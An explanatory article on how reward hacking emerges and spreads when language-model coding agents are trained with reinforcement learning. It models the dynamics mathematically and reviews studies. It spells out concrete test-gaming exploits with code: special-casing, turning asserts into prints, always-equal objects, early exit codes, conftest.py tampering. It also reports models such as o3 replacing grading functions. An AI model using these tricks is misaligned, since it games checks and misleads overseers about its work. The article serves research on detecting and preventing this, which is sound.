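# How reward hacking develops during reinforcement learning of language model agents

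## What reward hacking looks like in coding agents, and what would count as a step or a jump

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task its designers intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a system makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning to train coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit programs with little human help. The US standards agency NIST notes that these developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as a result. Automatic tests are the usual check on a coding agent's work, but a program can pass them without doing its job. How the more elaborate hacks develop during training is disputed. One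 may grow out of a cruder hack through small changes that each earn a little more reward, or it may appear complete in a single attempt and then become more common.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the behaviour to a shaping reward (partial credit meant to make learning easier) that had changed which strategy was best. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writes that simple algorithms found such behaviours "more or less by accident". METR, which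 tests new AI models, writes in its post on coding agents, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), that the boat agent had no general knowledge of races, whereas a modern language model can describe what its designers want and hack anyway.

### How a coding agent learns from tests

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because the training algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over what to write or do next. The policy works in an environment, which consists of a task, its files and tools, and a scoring program. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. It may be a single block of code, or a long session in which the agent reads a bug report, searches a repository, edits a few files and runs code. When the rollout ends, the test harness (the program that runs the tests) executes the agent's code and reports pass or fail, and the environment turns that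 result into a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the high-scoring rollouts more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less probable. That is one training step, and a run has hundreds or more.

Many of the published experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts of the same task. Each rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's spread. If one attempt in eight passes, that attempt gets a large positive advantage and the seven failures each get a small negative one. If all eight fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So a behaviour that never occurs in a rollout gets no reinforcement, however well it would have scored. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) builds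 on this point in a study of maths training with a second language model as the grader. Its runs used 32 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem for 300 steps, which gives 76,800 rollouts in which an unusual behaviour could occur.

Passing the tests is a proxy reward, the score that training uses. The true reward would measure whether the agent did the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy optimises the reward as implemented, even where it differs from what the designer intended. As a result, training can reinforce exploits that raise scores without improving the work, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, notes.

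The true reward is rarely easy to compute in real-world tasks, so researchers build tasks where it is. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle, a second holds the test, and the model may edit both. A rollout counts as a hack when the test passes but the expression does not solve the original puzzle. This definition works well for a puzzle with an exact answer. It is less reliable for ordinary code, where an honest but buggy program can pass weak tests and be counted as a hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that many of the apparent hacks in one of its runs were honest mistakes of this kind.

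### One task, solved and then hacked

Suppose the task is to write a function, `median`, that returns the middle value of a list of numbers, or the mean of the two middle values when the list has an even length. The agent can see two tests. The median of [3, 1, 2] must equal 2, and the median of [4, 1, 3, 2] must equal 2.5. An honest solution sorts the list and takes the middle:

```python
def median(numbers):
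    s = sorted(numbers)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The crudest hack is special-casing, which means returning the expected answers for known test inputs:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    return 2.5
```

This passes both tests and is wrong for almost every other list. A few extra tests that the agent has never seen will usually expose it. *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark for reward hacking (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), holds back up to ten such tests per problem. The paper also describes a grey area next to special-casing, where one agent solved small inputs by brute force and printed 0 for all large ones, guessing that most of the large tests had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues call this a heuristic solution rather than reward hacking. If hacks do grow by small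 steps, the first step would probably look like this, since the code is partly an honest attempt.

An agent allowed to edit the test file can leave its function wrong and rewrite the tests instead. For example, `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` stops with an error when the comparison is false, but a `print` statement in its place cannot fail. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models this kind of access, and the models came to use `print` statements in their successful hacks.

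The next hack leaves the test file alone. Python lets a programmer define what "equals" means for a new kind of object, so the agent can return one that equals everything:

```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(numbers):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

A model can pass a test by returning an object whose code makes it equal to anything. When the harness compares the object with 2, for example, the comparison returns true and the test passes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) shows a model solving a sorting task honestly at training step 20 and using an always-equal object on the same task at step 40. Similar hacks also occur outside small research models. METR caught o3, an OpenAI model, overriding the equality operator of a widely used machine learning library so that the scoring code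 would mark any answer correct.

The agent can also stop the tests from finishing. When a program ends, it returns a number, the exit code, to the operating system, and by convention zero means success. If the harness checks only the exit code, a function containing only `os._exit(0)` ends the process with a success code before the tests compare any results.

Last, the agent can interfere with the program that runs the tests. Pytest, the usual test runner for Python, loads a configuration file called `conftest.py` if it finds one in the working folder. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes how code in that file can change the reports so that failures appear as passes. An agent with wider permissions could replace the test runner, or the command shell that starts it, with a stub that reports success without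 running any tests. METR found that o3 did something similar on a programming-contest task, replacing the grading function with one that always returned a perfect score.

This list runs from crude to elaborate, ranked roughly by how much of the machinery around the task the agent has to understand to write the hack. Training may not pass through the stages in this order, or through more than one of them. Ranking by length of code would give quite a different order, since the early exit takes one line and special-casing a hundred tests takes a hundred. Some environments also rule out the cruder hacks. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, the model sees the problem statement but not the tests, so it has nothing to special-case except any worked examples in the statement. Other hacks don't fit the ordering, such as when the agents in *MiMo-V2.6* looked up the published fix for the bug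 they had to repair and copied it.

### Four questions inside the word "gradual"

Someone who says that reward hacking developed gradually in a training run may mean any of four things:

1. The hack rate, the share of rollouts at a given step that are hacks, rose smoothly.
2. The form of the hack changed by small edits, so that each version resembled the one before.
3. Each intermediate form earned more reward than its predecessor.
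4. Knowledge inside the model, of what the tests check and what they miss, grew before the behaviour did.

These can come apart, and most published plots bear only on the hack rate.

Suppose that at step 60 one rollout out of 256 contains `os._exit(0)` and passes, and that no earlier rollout contained anything like it. The update makes that line a little more probable, and over the following steps the count goes to 2, then 5, 12, 30, 70, 150 and 230. The plot is a smooth S-shaped curve, but every hack in it is the same line of code. The curve shows the spread of the hack, which is its growing share of rollouts after the discovery (the first rollout in which a working version occurs). It doesn't show how the hack came to exist. Rolling averages, which Khalifa and colleagues plot, as is common, smooth the curve further. A mean over several runs will also slope gently even if each run took off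 abruptly at a different step. Gradual development can also look like a jump. If a hack went through ten small revisions and only the tenth worked reliably, the rate would stay low and then rise sharply.

Studies also use different thresholds for the onset of a hack, which is the step at which the hack rate crosses the chosen threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets the threshold at half of all rollouts. Beigi and colleagues use a quarter of rollouts at two consecutive evaluations. Lyu and colleagues use a rise of five percentage points over the starting level, also at two consecutive evaluations. A run can therefore be well past onset by one definition and far from it by another, and none of the three definitions identifies when the model discovers the hack.

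It is hard to tell whether one form of hack developed from another through small edits, because a small change to the code can greatly change what it does. Changing an `assert` to a `print` alters only a few characters but removes the check. To go from special-casing to an always-equal object, the agent has to stop trying to supply right answers altogether. The order in which hacks appear is also weak evidence. If a run has many special-cased solutions at step 50 and many early exits at step 200, the exits may have developed from the special-casing or may be unrelated to it.

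Whether intermediate forms of a hack earn more reward depends on the scoring. The test in *Countdown-Code* gives one or zero, so a half-built exploit earns the same as an honest failure. An intermediate form can then raise reward only on average, by working on more tasks or failing less often than the form before it. For example, special-casing needs tests the agent can read, whereas an early exit works wherever the harness trusts the exit code, so a policy that moved from special-casing to early exits would gain reward even though each success earns the same. Beigi and colleagues instead reward the fraction of tests passed, so a program that special-cases two tests out of ten earns 0.2, and each further test it special-cases adds to that. The scheme of Wu and Tang falls in between, with half a point for code that compiles and three more for passing every test. A failed attempt to rewrite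 the tests can keep the half point, but so can a failed honest solution, so the partial credit does not favour the hack.

A graded path is a chain of behaviours in which each one is a small change from the last and earns more reward. A jump is a working hack that appears with no rewarded intermediate form before it. A string of failed hacks followed by a successful one is therefore still a jump, unless the failed hacks earned some reward.

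A model might work out what a test harness overlooks long before it acts on that knowledge, so knowledge and behaviour need separate tests. To test knowledge, Beigi and colleagues show a fixed set of programs to copies of the model saved at different points in training. They ask whether each program solves the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what mechanism would explain any difference. If the answers improve steadily while the behaviour stays honest, then a gradual change came before the hack, even if the hack itself appeared all at once. This would not show that training rewarded the knowledge for its own sake as an intermediate step, because a model that is getting better at reading code will probably also get better at reading test code.

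### Three readings, and what each predicts in the logs

The first explanation for an elaborate hack is graded refinement. The policy begins with a crude hack, perhaps a heuristic that cuts a corner, and training favours whichever variants pass more tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues that gives this idea some support. Models trained on a curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in fewer than one percent of held-out cases and under artificial conditions. Because the researchers designed the curriculum, the experiment shows only that models can progress to more serious hacks when someone arranges the intermediate steps. In ordinary coding runs, the Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) mentions that many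 new ways of reward hacking emerged in the later stages of training, which is consistent with refinement but also with the other explanations.

If the refinement account is right, the logs of a training run should contain the intermediate forms of the hack, in order, before the elaborate one. Each form should become more common, then decline as the next one replaces it, and rollouts from around the time of each replacement should combine parts of both forms. Each form should also earn a higher average reward than the one before it. Blocking the crude hack from the start of training would also test the account, since the elaborate hack should then appear late or never.

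A hack that is discovered by chance and then spreads doesn't need simpler hacks to lead up to it. The policy samples a very large number of rollouts, one of them contains a working exploit, and training makes that exploit more common. The logs should then show a period with no real hacks, a single rollout from which the later hacks derive, and then many near-copies of it. Timing should depend on luck, so repeated runs of the same recipe should start hacking at different training steps, perhaps with different hacks. Deng and colleagues do find that onset varies across repeated runs. Sampling more rollouts per task should lead to earlier discovery. Blocking a simpler hack should make little difference, unless that hack was already earning the reward that the new one would have earned.

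The third reading is recall, meaning that the model learned about the exploit before reinforcement learning began. Language models' training data includes a great deal of Python documentation and forum threads about exit codes and test configuration, and Hu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may simply draw out what a model learned from this text. The knowledge can also come from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example transcripts before reinforcement learning, if a few of those examples contain hacks. Some researchers deliberately add this knowledge through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented documents that describe the exploits.

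If a model recalls its hacks from training data, the first working hack in the logs should already be in finished, idiomatic form, down to the standard file names. The model should also produce the hack occasionally before reinforcement learning, or at least when a prompt asks for it. Repeated runs from the same starting model should tend to arrive at the same hack, and runs from models trained on different text should tend to arrive at different ones. Removing the relevant documents or transcripts from the training data should remove the hack. However, a model that can recall an exploit may still rarely use it unless asked. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on problems with 26 kinds of loophole, from trivial to hard, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

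Discovery and recall are hard to tell apart because both look like a jump during reinforcement learning, and they differ in how likely the model was to write the exploit before training began. Every possible rollout has some probability under the starting policy, so a nonzero probability isn't enough to show recall. The model must already produce the exploit as a unit, far more often than it would by combining the parts by chance. Such small probabilities are hard to measure. A hack that occurs once in 50,000 rollouts will probably appear at least once in a training run of 76,800, but a researcher who samples the starting model 10,000 times has about a four in five chance of never seeing it. More sophisticated estimation methods exist, but EleutherAI, in separate work on early warning signs, found that its method underestimated exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training.

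The readings can also overlap. A recalled exploit still has to spread, and an agent may later refine one it first found by luck, so it makes sense to judge each hack in each run separately.

Even then, the logs may lack the evidence, depending on what the researchers chose to count. Hu and colleagues label a submission a confirmed hack if it uses the early exit, the always-equal object or the `conftest.py` trick, passes the ordinary harness, and fails a stricter one. The stricter harness runs the same test inputs, so a program that special-cases them passes and is not counted as a hack. Hu and colleagues report that their Qwen models passed the strict harness mainly by hardcoding test cases. Their definition is reasonable for their purpose, which was to follow three known exploits from one agent to another. But it leaves out special-casing, the crudest step on a graded path, so a hack that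 grew out of special-casing would appear in their curves to have no precursor.

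## How training amplifies a rare exploit

Once a policy has produced a working hack, a fairly simple calculation can predict how fast the hack will spread from how often the policy writes it when training starts and how much more reward it earns than the policy's other attempts. The calculation doesn't explain how the policy came to write the hack at all, because the starting frequency is one of its inputs.

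### Probability times advantage

Suppose a policy has a handful of possible behaviours on one task. Each behaviour i has a number θᵢ, its logit, and the policy chooses that behaviour with probability πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ). The aim of training is to increase the average reward, J = Σ πᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is the reward for behaviour i. A small increase in θᵢ raises πᵢ in proportion to πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and lowers every other πⱼ in proportion to πᵢπⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

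∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage over the policy's average. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses this formula to explain why common behaviours tend to become more common. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the more frequent one gets the larger update, and its lead grows.

A real training run can't compute J exactly, because a language model has too many possible outputs. Instead, it samples N rollouts and estimates the slope of J from them. If behaviour i occurs nᵢ times and the average reward in the sample is r̄, the behaviour's logit changes in proportion to (nᵢ/N)(rᵢ − r̄). When nᵢ is zero, the logit doesn't change, but the behaviour's probability still can, because all the probabilities must add up to one. If honest solutions succeed and gain probability, an unsampled hack becomes slightly rarer.

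Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the training text showed a player switching to the hammer after two failures with the key. When the text showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 of these decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. Training also reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Switching is the correct move in this puzzle, not a hack, but the training algorithm responds only to reward, so a rare hack should be affected in the same way.

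GRPO replaces the bracket with its group-based advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a policy never solves a task honestly and writes a hack with probability 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one hack with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 percent. For a group of 64, the probability is 6.2 percent. The policy learns nothing from the other groups. When a group of 16 contains exactly one hack, its mean reward is 1/16 and its standard deviation is √15/16. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of √15, about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures an advantage of about −0.26. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage would be only 0.94.

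Developers face the same limit when they want to teach a model useful behavior. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large open-weight model to decline factual questions when it doesn't know the answer. The model rarely declined at first, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward. Reflection AI therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a set of examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess. For reinforcement learning, it then chose questions on which the model's sampled answers had earned different rewards.

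### The wait before take-off

With only two behaviours, hack and no hack, a single logit z is enough. The probability of the hack is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the hack earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is simply p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). Treating training steps as continuous time gives

dz/dt = c·p(1 − p)

where c combines the learning rate with the reward gap. The probability itself rises at p(1 − p) times the rate of z, so dp/dt = c·p²(1 − p)². While p is small this is roughly c·p², and the hack needs a time of about 1/(c·p₀) to take off from a starting probability p₀. A hack that starts out ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

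One of the two factors of p arises because the policy has to sample the hack before training can reward it. The other arises because a given rise in the logit adds less probability when the probability is low. In biology, usually only the second factor applies. A mutant with a fixed growth advantage gains log-odds (the same quantity as z) at a constant rate, so the time it takes to become common grows only with the logarithm of its initial rarity. Such a mutant takes about a third longer to reach half the population from one in 10,000 than from one in 1,000, whereas a hack in this model would take ten times as long to reach a probability of one half.

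Dividing by the group's spread changes the calculation. Rewards of one and zero have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the equation becomes

dz/dt = c·√(p(1 − p))

The wait is now about 2/(c·√p₀), so a hack that starts ten times rarer takes only about three times as long. The table below gives solutions of both equations for a hack that starts at 0.1 percent, with c set so that each curve reaches 10 percent at step 200.

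| Hack rate | Step, without normalisation | Step, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 181 | 150 |
| 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 50% | 203 | 218 |
| 90% | 205 | 237 |

Without normalisation, the hack rate only doubles by step 100, to 0.2 percent. It stays under one percent for 181 steps and later climbs from 10 to 90 percent in five steps. On an ordinary plot this would look like a sudden change in the model, although the same equation holds at every step and the hack itself never changes. With normalisation the rise is less steep, but for most of the time before it, the hack is still so rare that a check of a few dozen rollouts would miss it.

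The calculation assumes many samples, a single hack and no links between tasks. The square-root result depends heavily on the first assumption. In groups of 16, a hack with probability 0.001 almost always appears alone if it appears at all. Normalisation then multiplies its update by a fixed factor of about four, and the wait is proportional to 1/p₀ again. The square-root result also requires that nothing else earns reward. If honest attempts pass half the time, the group's rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and dividing by it roughly doubles the update however rare the hack is. So the faster growth needs very large groups on tasks that the policy can't solve honestly, but most published runs use groups of 64 or fewer.

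Reflection AI uses an equation of the first kind to forecast its own training. The log-odds of a behaviour grow in proportion to g·p(1 − p), where g is the number of within-group standard deviations by which the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives. The behaviour will spread if g is positive and shrink if it is negative. The researchers measured p and g from a few dozen scored groups before training, and estimated one learning constant from a single completed run. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler prediction, based on the best reward that the starting model reached in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. The behaviour equation also predicted whether changes to the reward would make misbehaviours more or less common.

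These results support the equation for habits that are already visible at the start, such as unnecessary formatting, one of the habits the company set out to reduce. A few dozen groups would rarely contain an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, so its g would be unknown. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for individual attempts within a strategy, with a random term for sampling effects. This term can determine the outcome for rare exploits.

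### Luck, competition and links between tasks

Geodesic simulated a policy with three options: failing, doing the task faithfully and hacking. Faithful work gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve 80 percent of the tasks, and hacking always gets 1. If both start equally likely, hacking becomes dominant, but if hacking starts out much rarer, faithful work becomes dominant first. Nearly every attempt fails at first, so both have large advantages and the more frequent one gets larger updates. As the average reward rises towards 0.8, the advantage of hacking falls towards 0.2, so hacking spreads about five times more slowly than it would on tasks the model can't do.

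The advantage is still positive, so the hack takes over in this model if training goes on for long enough. When Geodesic simulated finite samples, some runs sampled the hack early and learned it, even from starting points where the smooth equation predicted faithful work over the same number of steps. The post presents these toy simulations as aids to intuition.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested how much luck matters in actual training runs. They counted successful groups, those in which at least one rollout used the rare action and won. For M groups of N rollouts and a fixed success probability p, the expected number is M(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), which a researcher can calculate before training. The chance of take-off was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. Most of the 210 runs were all or nothing, with 138 learning the switch for none of the nine test rules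 and 53 learning it for all nine.

The total number of attempts was a worse predictor of whether the exploit would spread. With 102,400 attempts in total, it spread in nine in ten runs with groups of 4, but only one in ten with groups of 256. Large groups are more likely to contain several successes, and those after the first add little. Deng and colleagues find that hacking starts earlier with more rollouts per task. This is consistent with the group-size result if the number of tasks stays fixed, because more groups then contain at least one success.

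A training run as large as the one Lyu and colleagues used, with 9,600 groups of eight rollouts, should contain about 77 successful groups for a hack with probability 0.001 and about 8 for a hack with probability 0.0001. If the thresholds from the puzzle experiments applied, the first hack would usually become common and the second usually would not. The thresholds may well not apply, because the models in those experiments had at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the threshold changes with the training recipe. For example, dividing the advantage by the group's spread raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, although the one-logit model predicts that the division should help. One possible reason is that the division also enlarges the updates from groups in which the familiar action does well.

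A run that never learns a hack is weak evidence that the hack could not be learned. In the puzzle experiments, the switch had appeared in one decision in 232. When the researchers gave the runs four or eight times the original budget, it became common in 15 of 20 runs, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

Those experiments also show that when tasks are linked, behavior learned on some can spread to others. In one run, the policy never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on the other rules had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. A coding agent could similarly learn an early exit on a few tasks and then use it on tasks where it had never sampled one. In that case, the policy has to sample the general trick on some task, but not on every task, before training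 can reinforce it. A large set of tasks gives it more chances to do so.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reinforcing a habit in one environment also reinforces it in similar ones. The habit is reasoning about how to get reward, which can lead to hacking but is not itself a hack. Under the model's assumptions, a rarer habit can take over if the environments are more varied. The post describes several of those assumptions as unrealistic and leaves to future experiments the question of whether real curves would be S-shaped.

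### An exploit in two parts

So far the hack has been a single behaviour, but many exploits have several parts. An agent might need to find the file where the harness stores its results and then write a false result into it. Suppose the policy does each part with probability 0.01, independently of the other, and neither earns reward alone. Both occur with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 rollouts. At 256 rollouts per step, a working exploit appears every 39 steps on average.

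Now suppose that the first part earns some reward by itself and that training raises its probability to 0.5. The second part is as rare as before, but the two now occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.01, or once in 200 rollouts, which is more than once per step at the same batch size. Rewarding the first part has made the full exploit 50 times as frequent before the full exploit has earned any reward.

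The effect on the total wait is smaller, because the first part also needs time to spread. With one logit for each part, no normalisation and half credit for the first part alone, the pair reaches a rate of 50 percent in about a twelfth of the time it needs under all-or-nothing reward. The speedup would be larger for hacks with more parts. Three independent parts at 0.01 each would occur together once in a million rollouts, and many research runs sample fewer than that. If such elaborate hacks appeared regularly in short runs, either some of the partial versions were earning reward or the parts were not independent.

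The calculation assumes that the two parts of the exploit occur independently, which may not hold when the policy is a language model. Suppose the model has read about the exploit and, after writing the first part, writes the second part 50% of the time. Before any reinforcement learning, the pair then occurs with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or once in 200 rollouts, the same frequency that a rewarded intermediate step would have produced. Only the training logs can distinguish the two explanations. If the first part became common without the second before working exploits started to appear, that points to a rewarded intermediate step rather than recall.

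An incomplete exploit can earn reward only under partial credit, such as the fraction-of-tests reward that Beigi and colleagues use, and only if it changes the result of some tests. Partial credit also creates reward differences within groups that would otherwise have none. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains agents for educational tasks, credits graded rewards with keeping such differences present from the first update. But its policy already succeeded on about 45 percent of attempts in the first 20 updates, so its training did not start from very rare success.

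All-or-nothing reward sometimes works better than partial credit. Reflection AI trained its model to follow many instructions at once, with an average of about 22 requirements per prompt. Rewarding only the answers that met every requirement led to more complete successes than rewarding the average score across requirements. This is plausible if the starting model already meets all the requirements now and then. Graded reward would help most when complete successes are too rare to sample, but it also rewards partial successes that never lead to complete ones. The same holds for hacks. A policy that earns half the reward from a crude exploit may settle on it, especially if it would have to give up that exploit before finding a more rewarding one.

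### Traits that spread along with others

Training can also make the first step of an exploit common without rewarding the exploit itself. An agent may learn to read test files because this helps it debug honest code, and it then has half of what it needs to special-case the tests. Explaining why a trait became common therefore requires finding out which training pressures favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to identify what makes misaligned traits spread so that developers can act on the cause, and to bring measurement to a mostly qualitative debate. The framework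 addresses how a hack becomes more common, not how an agent first discovers it.

Separate work by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, addresses the same question with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. If s is the amount of the trait in an output, T is its average, and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before, then

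ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The covariance is selection, the part of the change that comes from making some outputs more likely than others. The second term is the part that comes from the same output getting a different score, which can happen when s measures something inside the model. Whether a piece of code is a hack doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so for hacks the second term is zero and only selection remains. If s is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the average ω of hacks minus the average ω of other rollouts, with the subtraction done first. The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in the one-logit model.

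A trait can covary positively with reward without causing it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint in each prompt that was sometimes wrong. The reward depended only on the correct answer. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. These hints were right more often than a random guess among four options, so following them correlated with reward during training. The summed covariances closely matched the measured rise in hint-following. But each estimate uses the model's probabilities from both before and after the update, so the method explains a change that has already happened. Forecasting a change also requires a model of how rewards turn into updates, such as Reflection AI's.

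Soubki and colleagues also simulated a policy with a fixed table of possible answers. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could neither rise nor fall, whatever correlation with reward the researchers set for it. A language model gives every possible hack some probability, but when a batch of rollouts contains no hack, the covariance between hacking and reward in that batch is still zero.

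## Where the first hack comes from

The equations for how a hack spreads take its starting frequency as given. Several research groups have deliberately changed that frequency before reinforcement learning. Some show the model a few finished hacks, some describe the hacks in its prompt, and others train it on documents that discuss them. If a model hacks only after such preparation, and uses the same kind of hack it was prepared with, it is probably recalling that hack. When a model hacks without preparation, the form of the hack is a clue to where it came from.

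### A puzzle the model can solve or rewrite

The arithmetic task that Khalifa and colleagues built for *Countdown-Code* allows the clearest comparison. The puzzle file, `solution.py`, has a blank for the answer:

```python
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]; target = 57; expr = None
```

The test file, `test.py`, checks whether the expression uses every number exactly once and equals the target. (Here, 83 − 96/6 − 10 works.) The model has to return both files in full, so in every rollout it retypes the puzzle and the test along with the answer. It can change the puzzle or the test without taking an extra action.

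Training uses the result of the returned test as the proxy reward, along with a basic reward for correct formatting. The true reward checks the expression against the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on this task with GRPO. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, although they had the same access to the test and would have earned the same reward for editing it. In the two that hacked, hacking rose sharply when honest progress levelled out.

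### A few hacks among the examples

The next experiment added supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts at the puzzles from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter training data this way. But in some attempts, o4-mini had failed to find a solution and edited the test instead. The filter kept these attempts because the edited test passed, so the final set unintentionally included roughly 190 hacks, about 1.2 percent of the examples.

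After five passes through this data, the models still hardly ever hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several models that had previously stayed honest were hacking. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training and exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. The evaluation rate depends partly on the sampling method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 percent of the time when it always chose its most probable next token, and 85.0 percent under ordinary random sampling.

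Khalifa and colleagues then removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward rose to about 0.78. The recall explanation predicts this result, which is good evidence that the hack came from the examples.

The examples did not have this effect on every model. Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero when it was trained on the same data. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent. The paper suggests that differences in the models' earlier training may be responsible but doesn't test this.

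To measure the effect of the dose, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with hacks until hacks made up 5, 10 or 20 percent of it. They tested three models with 3 billion parameters each. Hacking developed most slowly at the 5 percent dose in all three. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking about 80 percent of the time at every dose, so the dose affected only the timing. For the other two, the lowest dose also led to less hacking in the end. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 percent, compared with 45 to 52 percent at the higher doses.

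These numbers are harder to interpret next to the earlier runs. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate stayed below 20 percent after it saw roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, yet reached 80 percent after it saw 100 hacks among 2,000, so the absolute number of hacks can't explain the difference. Their share of the data may have mattered, or the larger set may have given the model more honest practice. More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60 percent of the time with no example hacks, around three times its rate when hacks made up 5 percent of the data. The other 95 percent consisted of correct solutions, so the fine-tuning probably made honest work more rewarding while also making the hack more familiar.

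### Rewriting the test or moving the target

Khalifa and colleagues sorted the hacks of one model that had seen examples and one that had not, and found that the two also hacked in different ways. Nearly every hack by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on the o4-mini examples, replaced the test function with one that always returns `True`. Every hack by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in `solution.py` and left the test unchanged. About 7 percent of these hacks also changed the numbers.

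The paper prints an attempt by each model at the puzzle above. The 7B model fails to find a solution, reasons that overriding the test will guarantee a pass, and hands in an empty string as its expression. This is what o4-mini did, in the same circumstances. The 3B model tries three expressions, which come to 29, 163 and 175. It decides that the puzzle may contain an error, calls 175 the closest it can get (29 is closer), and returns this:

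```python
numbers = [6, 83, 96, 10]; target = 175; expr = '96+83+6-10'
```

Changing the target is much closer to honest work than rewriting the test. The model has done real arithmetic, used each number once and left the test unchanged. If it had kept `target = 57`, the same answer would have been an ordinary failure. So the hack looks like a relaxed version of the honest task, in which the model solves a puzzle it chose itself when it can't solve the one it was given.

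The all-or-nothing test gives no credit for a half-finished hack. But it does reward honest solutions, which builds habits the hack also needs, such as writing a valid expression and returning both files in the right format. A policy that solves the puzzles it can and changes the target on the rest earns more on average than one that only solves puzzles. By the definition used here, this reward creates a graded path with a single step, which starts from the honest task instead of from a cruder hack.

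The hack also seems to have developed no further. Moving the target already earns full reward on any puzzle, so rewriting the test would have earned nothing more, and the 3B model shows no sign of doing so. The result supports the idea that a crude hack can develop from honest work, but not the idea that an elaborate hack then develops from the crude one.

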